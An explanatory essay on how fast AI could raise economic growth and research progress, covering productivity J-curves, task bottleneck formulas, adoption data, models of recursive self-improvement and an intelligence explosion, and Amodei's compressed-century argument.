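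Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, a little over half in 1919, and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity growth jumped only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened, and David attributed roughly half of that jump to electric motors. A lag of the same length after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would put AI's main gains in the early 2060s.

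Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) summarises their idea that a technology with many uses can require large investments in organisation and skills, mostly unmeasured by statisticians, before the measured gains appear.

Suppose 100 workers each make one unit a day, and their employer takes eight of them off the line for a year to redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 92 units, and measured productivity falls by 8 percent because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. When all 100 workers return to the line, they make 120 units a day. Measured productivity is now 30 percent above its low point, but the real improvement on the old method is 20 percent, and part of that is a return on the year of redesign. Measured productivity is therefore too low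 at first and grows too fast later, so its graph is shaped like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, for computer hardware and software, including such hidden investments would make the level of US total factor productivity in 2017 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

*We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI*, from the Adam Smith Institute, quotes the economist Torsten Slok's observation that the AI boom is visible in investment data and share prices but not yet in productivity statistics. We would expect this in the early years of a J-curve, but also if AI did little for productivity, so we can't tell from flat figures which is true. Better evidence for the J-curve would be a rise in the time that firms spend on retraining and redesign, followed by productivity gains in the same firms.

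### The bottleneck formula

The second reason for slow change is bottlenecks, which are steps that AI doesn't speed up. Most products need many tasks, so bottlenecks would slow change even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow. We can use the task model from the previous section to calculate how much a bottleneck limits the gains from AI.

Let output Y depend on a large number of equally important tasks, with yᵢ the amount of task i that gets done:

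Y = (average of yᵢ^((e−1)/e))^(e/(e−1))

Here e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If e is 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes simpler:

Y = 1 / (average of 1/yᵢ)

At first, workers spread themselves evenly across the tasks, so every yᵢ is 1 and output Y is 1. Now suppose AI does a share s of the tasks for free, in any quantity. For those tasks yᵢ is infinite, so 1/yᵢ is zero. For the other tasks 1/yᵢ is still 1. The average of 1/yᵢ therefore falls from 1 to 1−s, and output rises to 1/(1−s), which means it doubles when AI does half the tasks.

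The people who used to do the automated tasks are now idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1−s) times as many workers, which multiplies output by 1/(1−s) again. With half the tasks free, output is now four times its original level. For any value of e below one, the same two steps give

Output per worker, if nobody moves = (1/(1−s))^(e/(1−e))

Output per worker, if everyone moves = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−e))

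The second line is an upper limit, because the cost of a task can't fall below zero and few people can switch jobs without losing any skill. The table uses 0.5, the value in Korinek and colleagues' model, and 0.3, the main assumption of Chad Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti.

| Share of tasks AI does for free | e = 0.3, nobody moves | e = 0.3, everyone moves | e = 0.5, nobody moves | e = 0.5, everyone moves |
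|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

*Output per worker, with 1 as the starting level.*

In the table's last column, the ceiling rises from fourfold when AI does half the tasks to a hundredfold when it does nine-tenths, so most of the possible gain comes late, when few bottlenecks remain. But a fourfold rise over 15 years is still growth of 9.7 percent a year, and a hundredfold rise over 30 years is 16.6 percent. Bottlenecks alone therefore don't rule out very fast growth. Whether it happens depends on how soon AI takes over most tasks, how well displaced workers fit into the rest, and whether e is closer to 0.3 or 0.5.

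### Weak links in past and future growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slowest tasks weak links and use them to explain both past growth and the likely effects of AI. They base their estimate of e on many studies of how easily machines replace labour, which almost always find an elasticity below one. An average of many studies gives about 0.3, while two recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti chose the low end because those papers measure an upper limit for substitution between tasks.

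They also point to computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Instead, the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing became so abundant that other inputs limited output.

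According to Jones and Tonetti, machines have nevertheless driven most past growth, because they improve faster than people do. Total factor productivity (TFP) in US private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti split this into a baseline of −0.1 percent and a contribution from machines, which improved 3.6 points a year faster than people. They calculate that contribution by multiplying the 3.6 points by capital's 35 percent share of income. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth, because faster machines on a fixed set of tasks add little once the weak links, the tasks that improve slowly, limit output.

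The measure of automation is the weak point here. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks that machines had taken over, which rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

For the future, they begin with two extreme cases. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so AI that did all of it for free would raise GDP by about 2 percent if e is 0.5, and less if e is 0.3. AI that did all cognitive work, which they count as a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18 percent (19 without their rounding). These gains look small because they leave displaced workers and their equipment idle, as in the table's "nobody moves" columns. If everyone moved to the remaining work and did it equally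 well, GDP would rise by 78 percent instead of 19. A laid-off accountant who retrains as a carer would fall somewhere between idle and equally productive.

They then simulate decades of growth, in which automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. In this version, the results look the same for 75 years whether people always keep 3 percent of tasks or AI eventually takes all of them. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, but its results for the years before are informative. This faster path starts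 from growth of 4.2 percent, so the economy would first have to grow about twice as fast as it does today.

Some readers think even the faster version is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports a fastest scenario of 13 percent growth by 2040, but predicts at least 30 percent because it expects earlier automation. Epoch AI questions how much bottlenecks matter before automation is complete. In its *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulated growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent.

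Epoch's substitution setting corresponds to an e of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3. If 30 percent of tasks are free, the bottleneck formula gives a ceiling of about 2.5 times today's output per worker with Epoch's value and about 1.7 times with Jones and Tonetti's. An economy growing at 20 percent a year would reach the first ceiling in five years and the second in less than three. Epoch's model also includes investment, which the formula leaves out. Still, the comparison suggests that 20 percent growth with 30 percent automation would be brief unless automation kept spreading.

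### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory, and an ordinary textbook model can produce it. The limit the coffee shop reached with its espresso machines disappears if machines can also do the workers' jobs. But Moll and Imas argue that the models behind such growth need five assumptions to hold at once, and that some probably won't within 10 to 15 years.

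The assumption that AI will quickly automate the whole economy is weakest for physical work and care. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI will do little for productivity in childcare, elderly care, construction and hospitality. It predicts larger gains in manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about 20 percent of the US and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by 20 percent. That estimate is generous because it assumes people will buy twice as much of these sectors' output at the old prices. If the elasticity of substitution (e) between their output and everything else is 0.5, the gain is between 11 and 13 percent. However, the estimate also leaves out gains from automating office work in other industries, although the same article puts up to half of British and American jobs at risk of automation. The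 assumption probably won't hold for the whole economy within 15 years unless robots improve as quickly as language models have, but it could hold for most office work.

**Continued high spending on what AI produces.** AI-made goods will add little to measured growth if their share of spending shrinks as they get cheaper, as happened with artificial light. The history of computers suggests that it will shrink. Spending would then move to things AI doesn't make, including goods and services whose value comes partly from a person's involvement, which Imas calls the relational sector in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, wonders whether people serving one another could ever be a large part of the economy. But even a small set of human services can end up with most of the spending if everything else becomes nearly free. However, AI's share could stay high if it creates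 new goods that people want badly enough.

**Growth needs buyers for the output and firms that invest to produce it.** Imas describes an island economy of fish and coconuts in which machines come to do all the work. The workers then earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could make 10,000 units, but their owners want only 200 in total, so output falls. This result depends on the owners already having everything they want. Real owners can buy new kinds of goods or build more machines, and governments can tax owners and give the money to everyone else. A permanent collapse in demand therefore seems unlikely. A temporary slump while incomes move from workers to owners seems more plausible.

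Investment may be the harder half of the assumption. If machines do all the work, growth equals the share of output that people invest, times the output each dollar of capital yields in a year, minus the rate at which capital wears out. Jones and Tonetti use an investment rate of 20 percent, capital worth 2.5 years of output, and wear of 5 percent a year. If fully automated capital yielded the same 40 cents per dollar as capital does now, the result would be

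0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.03

or 3 percent a year, even with no human bottlenecks left. Growth of 15 percent would require people to invest half of everything they produce, or capital that yields two and a half times as much. The AI build-out is already large, at $2.4 trillion according to The Korea Times, but that sum covers many years and several countries.

**No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that when production depends on every link in a chain, an attacker can do great damage by breaking one, for example in the financial system. But a single incident would have to be enormous to keep growth below 10 percent. If the economy would otherwise grow by 12 percent, an attack that reduces output by 2 percent still leaves growth at nearly 10 percent that year, and repairs add to growth the next year. Cyber incidents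 would slow growth more if they kept happening, or if they frightened firms into keeping AI away from their most important systems.

**Explosive growth in technology because AI automates research.** Moll and Imas include this assumption because, as the investment calculation shows, automation without steadily better machines raises output to a new level and growth then settles down. Jones gives an example of why research might speed up less than expected. Computers can do a huge matrix calculation in an instant, but people still decide which calculation is worth doing. If AI learns to make that choice too, one of the main objections to this assumption no longer applies.

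Moll and Imas are probably too strict in saying that all five assumptions must hold. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent in the last year with AI doing only 30 percent of the economy's work and without explosive technological progress. A few years of double-digit growth therefore don't require all five assumptions, though fifteen such years would require much more, because the economy would have to become four to eight times as large. The assumptions also depend on one another. AI that automated research could help engineers build better robots, which would make economy-wide automation and higher returns on capital more likely.

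### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

The main reply to the historical argument is that firms can adopt AI agents with much less reorganisation than electric motors required. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. Factory owners needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electricity, but an agent can read a firm's existing files, write in its email system and follow instructions that managers wrote for people. Firms can rent agents by the hour over the internet, and a new firm can design its work around them from the first day.

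Developers' revenue supports this reply. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. It had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times. That month, a source told Reuters that Anthropic's was over $65 billion. Few companies have ever grown so fast from such a size. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* claims that AI firms' revenue has plateaued far below what would justify their spending, but it gives no figures. The reports up to August show no plateau. Still, even if the two companies' combined $105 billion came entirely from American customers, it would equal only a third of 1 percent of US GDP.

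Individuals also took up AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. They focus on how much people used it, which the survey estimated at between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Ruan cites a later study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that workers adopted chatbots rapidly but that the effects on earnings and recorded hours were small. People can start using a chatbot in a minute, so rapid adoption doesn't show how soon employers will redesign jobs around it.

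Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18 percent of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). That is a rise of six percentage points a year. At this pace, half of US firms would use AI by about early 2031. Electric motors' share of factory power rose more slowly, by a little over two percentage points a year between 1899 and 1919. But this comparison exaggerates AI's relative speed, because the Census counts a firm as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

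Larger companies are further ahead in using agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. If agents fitted into existing work without much reorganisation, their effect on profits should have appeared soon after firms adopted them. A year may be too short to judge, but so far agents seem to be spreading faster than their benefits.

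Programming helps show why, because AI is very good at it and programmers adopted it early. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, with no matching increase in downloads. The bottleneck formula can reproduce the gap between coding and releases. With e at 0.5, making code 2.8 times as plentiful raises releases by 30 percent if writing code is about 36 percent of the work behind a release and the rest, such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks, continues at its old pace. We don't know that 36 percent is the right share, and AI may take over testing sooner than most other human work. But the lack of extra downloads suggests that demand is also limited, since people have only so much time for new apps.

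Overcoming Bias adds that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to rise if AI made programmers much more productive. That expectation holds only if customers buy a lot more software when it gets cheaper. If they don't, programmers could become far more productive while their total pay stays flat or falls.

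## Whether AI that does research speeds up its own progress

The last of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth was explosive technological progress from AI automating research. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) names two ways machines could raise growth: they could reproduce themselves or improve themselves. The investment calculation in the previous section covered reproduction and gave growth of only 3 percent a year at today's returns. Self-improvement could raise those returns repeatedly through a research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and the better AI speeds up research further.

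The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow down even when machines do all the research.

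### The ideas equation

Economists usually describe research with an equation that goes back to work by Chad Jones in 1995:

Growth rate of A = c × S^L × A^(−B)

A is the level of technology, which for a whole economy usually means TFP. S is research input, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

L measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. If L is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. L is lower if they often duplicate each other's work. At 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent.

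B measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If B were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same rate forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that a fixed number isn't enough in fields such as farming, drug development and computer hardware. To keep the density of computer chips doubling every two years, for example, the industry came to need 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, their work gives a B of 3.1 if L is 1.

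With those values, every time A doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes 8.6 times as much research. To keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year, research input has to grow by 3.1 percent a year. If firms and governments stopped adding researchers, growth would be a quarter slower by the time A had risen 10 percent.

### When better technology adds researchers

A better plough doesn't do research, so S has so far depended mostly on how many people a society trains and pays to do it. AI researchers would be programs running on chips. If a developer makes those programs twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research input then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

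Growth rate of A = constant × A^(L−B)

Growth speeds up as technology improves if the ratio r = L/B is greater than 1, and slows down if it is less than 1. This ratio is the number of times technology eventually doubles when research input doubles once and stays at that level. For the whole economy, r is 1/3.1, or 0.32, so doubling research would raise the level of technology by 25 percent in the long run.

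Suppose a government pays for enough extra research to bring A to twice the level it would otherwise have reached. If research input rises with A, that doubling of A also doubles research input, which adds another 0.32 of a doubling. The extra 0.32 adds 0.10, the 0.10 adds 0.03, and so on:

1 + 0.32 + 0.10 + 0.03 + … = 1/(1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.5

The government's push therefore produces about 1.5 doublings in total, which raises A to 2.8 times its original path instead of twice. If r is 0.9, the total is ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. If r is one or more, each round adds at least as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. If r is above one, technology in the equation becomes infinite within a finite time. In reality, the physical limits of computation would bring r below one at some point, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

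### Estimates for AI software

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI software, with the number of chips held fixed. Its estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three fields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the fields are 1.40 for L and 1.01 for B.

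If AI did all AI research, each doubling of software quality would make progress 31 percent faster, so each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues put the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. The next two would take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

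The estimates behind this calculation are very uncertain. For two of the three fields, the 90 percent intervals include values of r below one, at which progress would slow down. An L of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas economists usually assume that L is at most 1. If we set L to 1 and keep the same r, the conclusion still holds, and progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. However, the conclusion would not hold if r were modestly lower.

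When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. For the economy, that is 1 percent divided by 3.1 percent, or 0.32. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency has tripled every year while the staff and chips of AI companies have also roughly tripled, which gives an r of about 1. The value may be higher for AI because AI research is younger than research in farming or medicine and has more easy gains left. Some easy gains are already gone, such as removing duplicated text from training data, which developers can do only once.

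The software estimates may also count gains that came from more chips as the work of researchers. Computing power grew very quickly in the same years, and some discoveries, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), improve large models far more than small ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of software tools, and including them would raise r. The size of both errors is unknown, and because r is about 1, even a small error could move it from one side of 1 to the other.

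### Before AI can do all the research

These calculations assume full automation, which may be years away or may never happen. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks what happens while people still do some of the tasks. He objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable, because the equation then implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

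In his model, AI progress has to raise both capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, which is the amount of research that one chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, and the ceiling is the same as in the bottleneck formula when everyone moves to the remaining work. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, research could become at most 5.9 times as productive if AI did half the tasks, however many copies of it a company ran. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

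The acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if the returns on efficiency and capability are both above one. The return on efficiency is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The return on capability is the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in research.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every four to seven months. As it lengthens, fewer research tasks are too long for AI, and he infers how fast their share shrinks from how long research tasks take people. The resulting return is 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, the return is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws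 all the inputs at random from their likely ranges, both returns exceed one in 49 percent of the draws.

We shouldn't read this as a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips they would need for training and experiments. A shortage of chips for that work could stop an acceleration in many of the favourable draws. Inferring research ability from tasks with a measured length is also a large step, because choosing a promising question isn't just a longer version of fixing a program.

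### Loops through chips and money

So far we have assumed that the number of chips is fixed. But AI can help design better chips, and companies can buy more of them with the money AI earns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) works out the conditions under which several connected feedback loops of this kind accelerate together.

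An invented example with software and hardware shows how their condition works. Suppose that improving either technology by 1 percent raises the next year's addition to that technology by 0.6 percent and the next year's addition to the other by 0.5 percent. Either technology's feedback loop would fade by itself, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both technologies improve by 1 percent, the next addition to each rises by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 percent. Additions then grow faster than the technologies themselves, so progress accelerates. Mathematicians call the 1.1 the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects. With any number of technologies, growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1.

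A low r in one field therefore doesn't settle the question for the whole economy. According to Chan and colleagues, the model can produce an explosion even when some tasks resist automation, if AI takes over research in both software and hardware quickly enough. This result shows what could happen in principle, but nobody has measured how hard the remaining tasks will be to automate.

One of the loops needs no research. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens within single companies. However, investors still supply most of the money AI companies spend, so for now the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as on revenue.

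GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, is built around this investment loop. The modelled economy divides its output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips and in research on hardware and software. More computing power and better software let AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The model also makes very rapid expansion costly. But investment is probably still faster in the model than it would be in practice, because the model assumes that investors plan ahead for the best long-run result, and real investors can't know how many tasks the next trillion dollars of chips would automate.

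The loops also differ in speed. A developer can use a better program for the next research task almost at once, while factories and data centres take years to build. Software progress could therefore speed up before hardware progress does, or run out of easy improvements before the new chips arrive.

### Chips for experiments, and time

AI research takes computing power to run experiments and train models, as well as to run any AI systems doing the research. By one estimate, only about 10 percent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of released models. The rest went mainly to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

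A very large automated workforce would leave each researcher with little computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues divide the amount of text OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount an AI system generates while doing a day's worth of research work. They estimate a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million but had the same chips for experiments, each researcher would have a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

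This problem is more serious the larger the experiments have to be. Suppose a useful test had to be at least 1 percent as large as the biggest training run. A company could then run at most 100 tests for the cost of one such run, no matter how many ideas its AI researchers had. More efficient software wouldn't help if it made the tests and the big run equally cheaper. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu concluded from limited data that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow with the largest runs. But developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and millions of AI researchers might get better at this. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

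Some work takes time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, so developers couldn't wait for a full training run. They would have to improve one model repeatedly after its initial training, or use efficiency gains to make the runs much shorter. Both are possible, but we don't know how much either could speed up progress.

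AI may also speed up some parts of AI research more than others. If two steps each use half the computing power and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that ends when the slower step limits further progress. They expect AI to do best where it can check its own work cheaply, such as when making a program run faster. Designing a new kind of model is harder to check because the design can be tested only after expensive training.

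AI might speed up its own research inside AI companies but hardly change the rest of the economy or most people's lives. Systems could become extremely good at improving software while improving only slowly at running a hospital or a building site, because those jobs need data that no program can generate for itself.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. By their estimate, the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster, because developers are building more chips, running AI more efficiently on each one and making it more capable. This growth adds little to the world's total research effort while AI does only a tiny share of it. Once AI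 contributes about as much as all human researchers, a few more years of similar growth would multiply the total many times. The argument doesn't depend on r being above one, since much of the growth comes from building and buying more chips.

The ideas equation lets us estimate how much research it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. At 1 percent a year, TFP rises 2.7-fold in 100 years. If L is 1 and B is 3.1, sustaining that growth would require research input to grow by 3.1 percent a year, and the total gain would depend only on the total amount of research done. If we call today's annual research one unit, the century would use about 684 units. Doing it all in ten years would take an average of 68 times today's research effort. If researchers duplicated each other's work so much that L was only 0.5, with r unchanged, it would take about 570 times today's effort.

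If AI's research effort grew more than tenfold a year after matching that of humans, it could pass 68 times today's total within two years. At that rate, duplicated work would delay this by perhaps a year. The argument is therefore weakest in its assumption that thinking is the right measure of research.

Much research outside software is physical. Biologists wait for cells to grow, and engineers must build a machine before testing it. By the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5, a 68-fold increase would require AI to do 88 percent of research tasks for free if all the displaced researchers moved to the remaining work, and almost 99 percent if none did. That would include most laboratory work. Better planning could reduce the number of experiments, and robots could do many of them, so physical work doesn't make a century of progress in a decade impossible. But the estimate depends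 on robots and laboratories as much as on the growth of AI's cognitive work.

Korinek and colleagues get a far smaller effect in the Anthropic Institute's model. Even in its extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. In this model, research's share of GDP rises slowly and by the same amount with or without AI, so AI adds to research only by making the economy larger. By 2030 it increases research input by about a third, far less than 68-fold. If that increase lasted, it would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of the gain would take decades.

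The paper calls the effect a likely lower bound because its model leaves out important feedback between research and automation. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive, but they don't make AI better or let it take over more tasks. Any self-improvement by AI is already part of the inputs chosen for each scenario. The 0.6 percent therefore measures how much a richer economy adds to research by 2030, and it isn't evidence that AI can't speed up AI research.

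### What AI companies' figures show

Almost all the direct evidence comes from AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026, although Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

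These figures measure how much AI companies use AI, not how fast AI improves. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet the company has reported no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. Both can be true because research involves more than coding. If, for illustration, coding is half of research work and the rest continues at its old pace, coding eight times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, again with an elasticity of 0.5. AI systems still have trouble with some of the other work. For example, the version of GPT-6 that OpenAI tested failed some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

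Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such reports into an estimate of the loop's strength. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, and multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, their r of about 1. The second is the response of capability to efficiency, 6.5, which means that a 1 percent gain in software efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The third is how much more productive AI research becomes with each additional point, which must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for the product to exceed one.

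They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, based on what engineers say about their own productivity. The product is then 0.59, and they conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. The loop would still matter a great deal, because by the sum used earlier for r, an outside push to AI progress would grow to about 2.4 times its original size. They also think the 9 percent figure has been rising.

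The threshold changes a lot with the estimate of software progress. The table uses four estimates from the paper and keeps the paper's other inputs the same. The two lowest estimates cover only improvements to a model's initial training, and the other two cover all software improvements.

| Gain in software efficiency per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
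| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent is already enough. An acceleration may still not have begun, because research effort may have grown much faster than threefold a year since companies started running so many coding agents, which would push the threshold back up. Engineers may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In surveys by METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic gave a figure of roughly 4 for one of its models.

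Chan and colleagues cite this calculation when they write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, so their paper is not independent confirmation. The field is also small enough that the same few people often appear on several papers. Korinek, for instance, is an author of the Anthropic Institute's model, the study of connected loops and the paper by Chan and colleagues.

Companies could settle some of this by publishing how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research, the last of which has no public data. Better estimates of how fast software efficiency improves would help even more. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing that rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for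 efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

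## How fast AI could help solve major problems

Faster research helps only once people use the results, which takes time. However quickly AI designs a new drug or power station, doctors still have to test the drug on patients and builders still have to build the power station. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, the October 2024 essay that introduced the idea of a compressed century, takes these delays into account. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

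Those 5 to 10 years start once there is what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He also described a world in which everything goes right and gave no probability for it. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress therefore applies only if powerful AI exists and nothing goes badly wrong with it.

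### The returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output an economy would get from one more worker or machine the marginal return. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task and how soon. He names five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system.

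- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power lets us predict only slightly further ahead.
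- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back things that work. His examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Some of these limits can loosen with time. AI might develop cell cultures that replace experiments on live animals, or help build the bigger accelerator that the physicists need. Amodei therefore expects the other limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less later. He thinks AI will probably improve itself, but that this will speed up the rest of science less than people imagine, because the other limits remain.

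### Why biology might move ten times as fast

Amodei bases his figure on a small number of major discoveries. By his estimate, biologists make about one a year, and these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. They are usually new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI would raise the rate to at least ten a year, so biologists would make as many major discoveries in 5 to 10 years as they otherwise would in 50 to 100.

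He gives several reasons for thinking that these discoveries depend on talent. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small, and few people believed in them at first. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on many at once. He cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle. Its creators had just won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

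Hindsight makes some of this evidence look stronger than it is. We know about the bacterial immune system because it turned out to be useful, but a biologist in 1990 couldn't easily tell it from the other bacterial oddities that led nowhere. Scientists who succeed once also get more money and better students, so repeated success doesn't come from skill alone.

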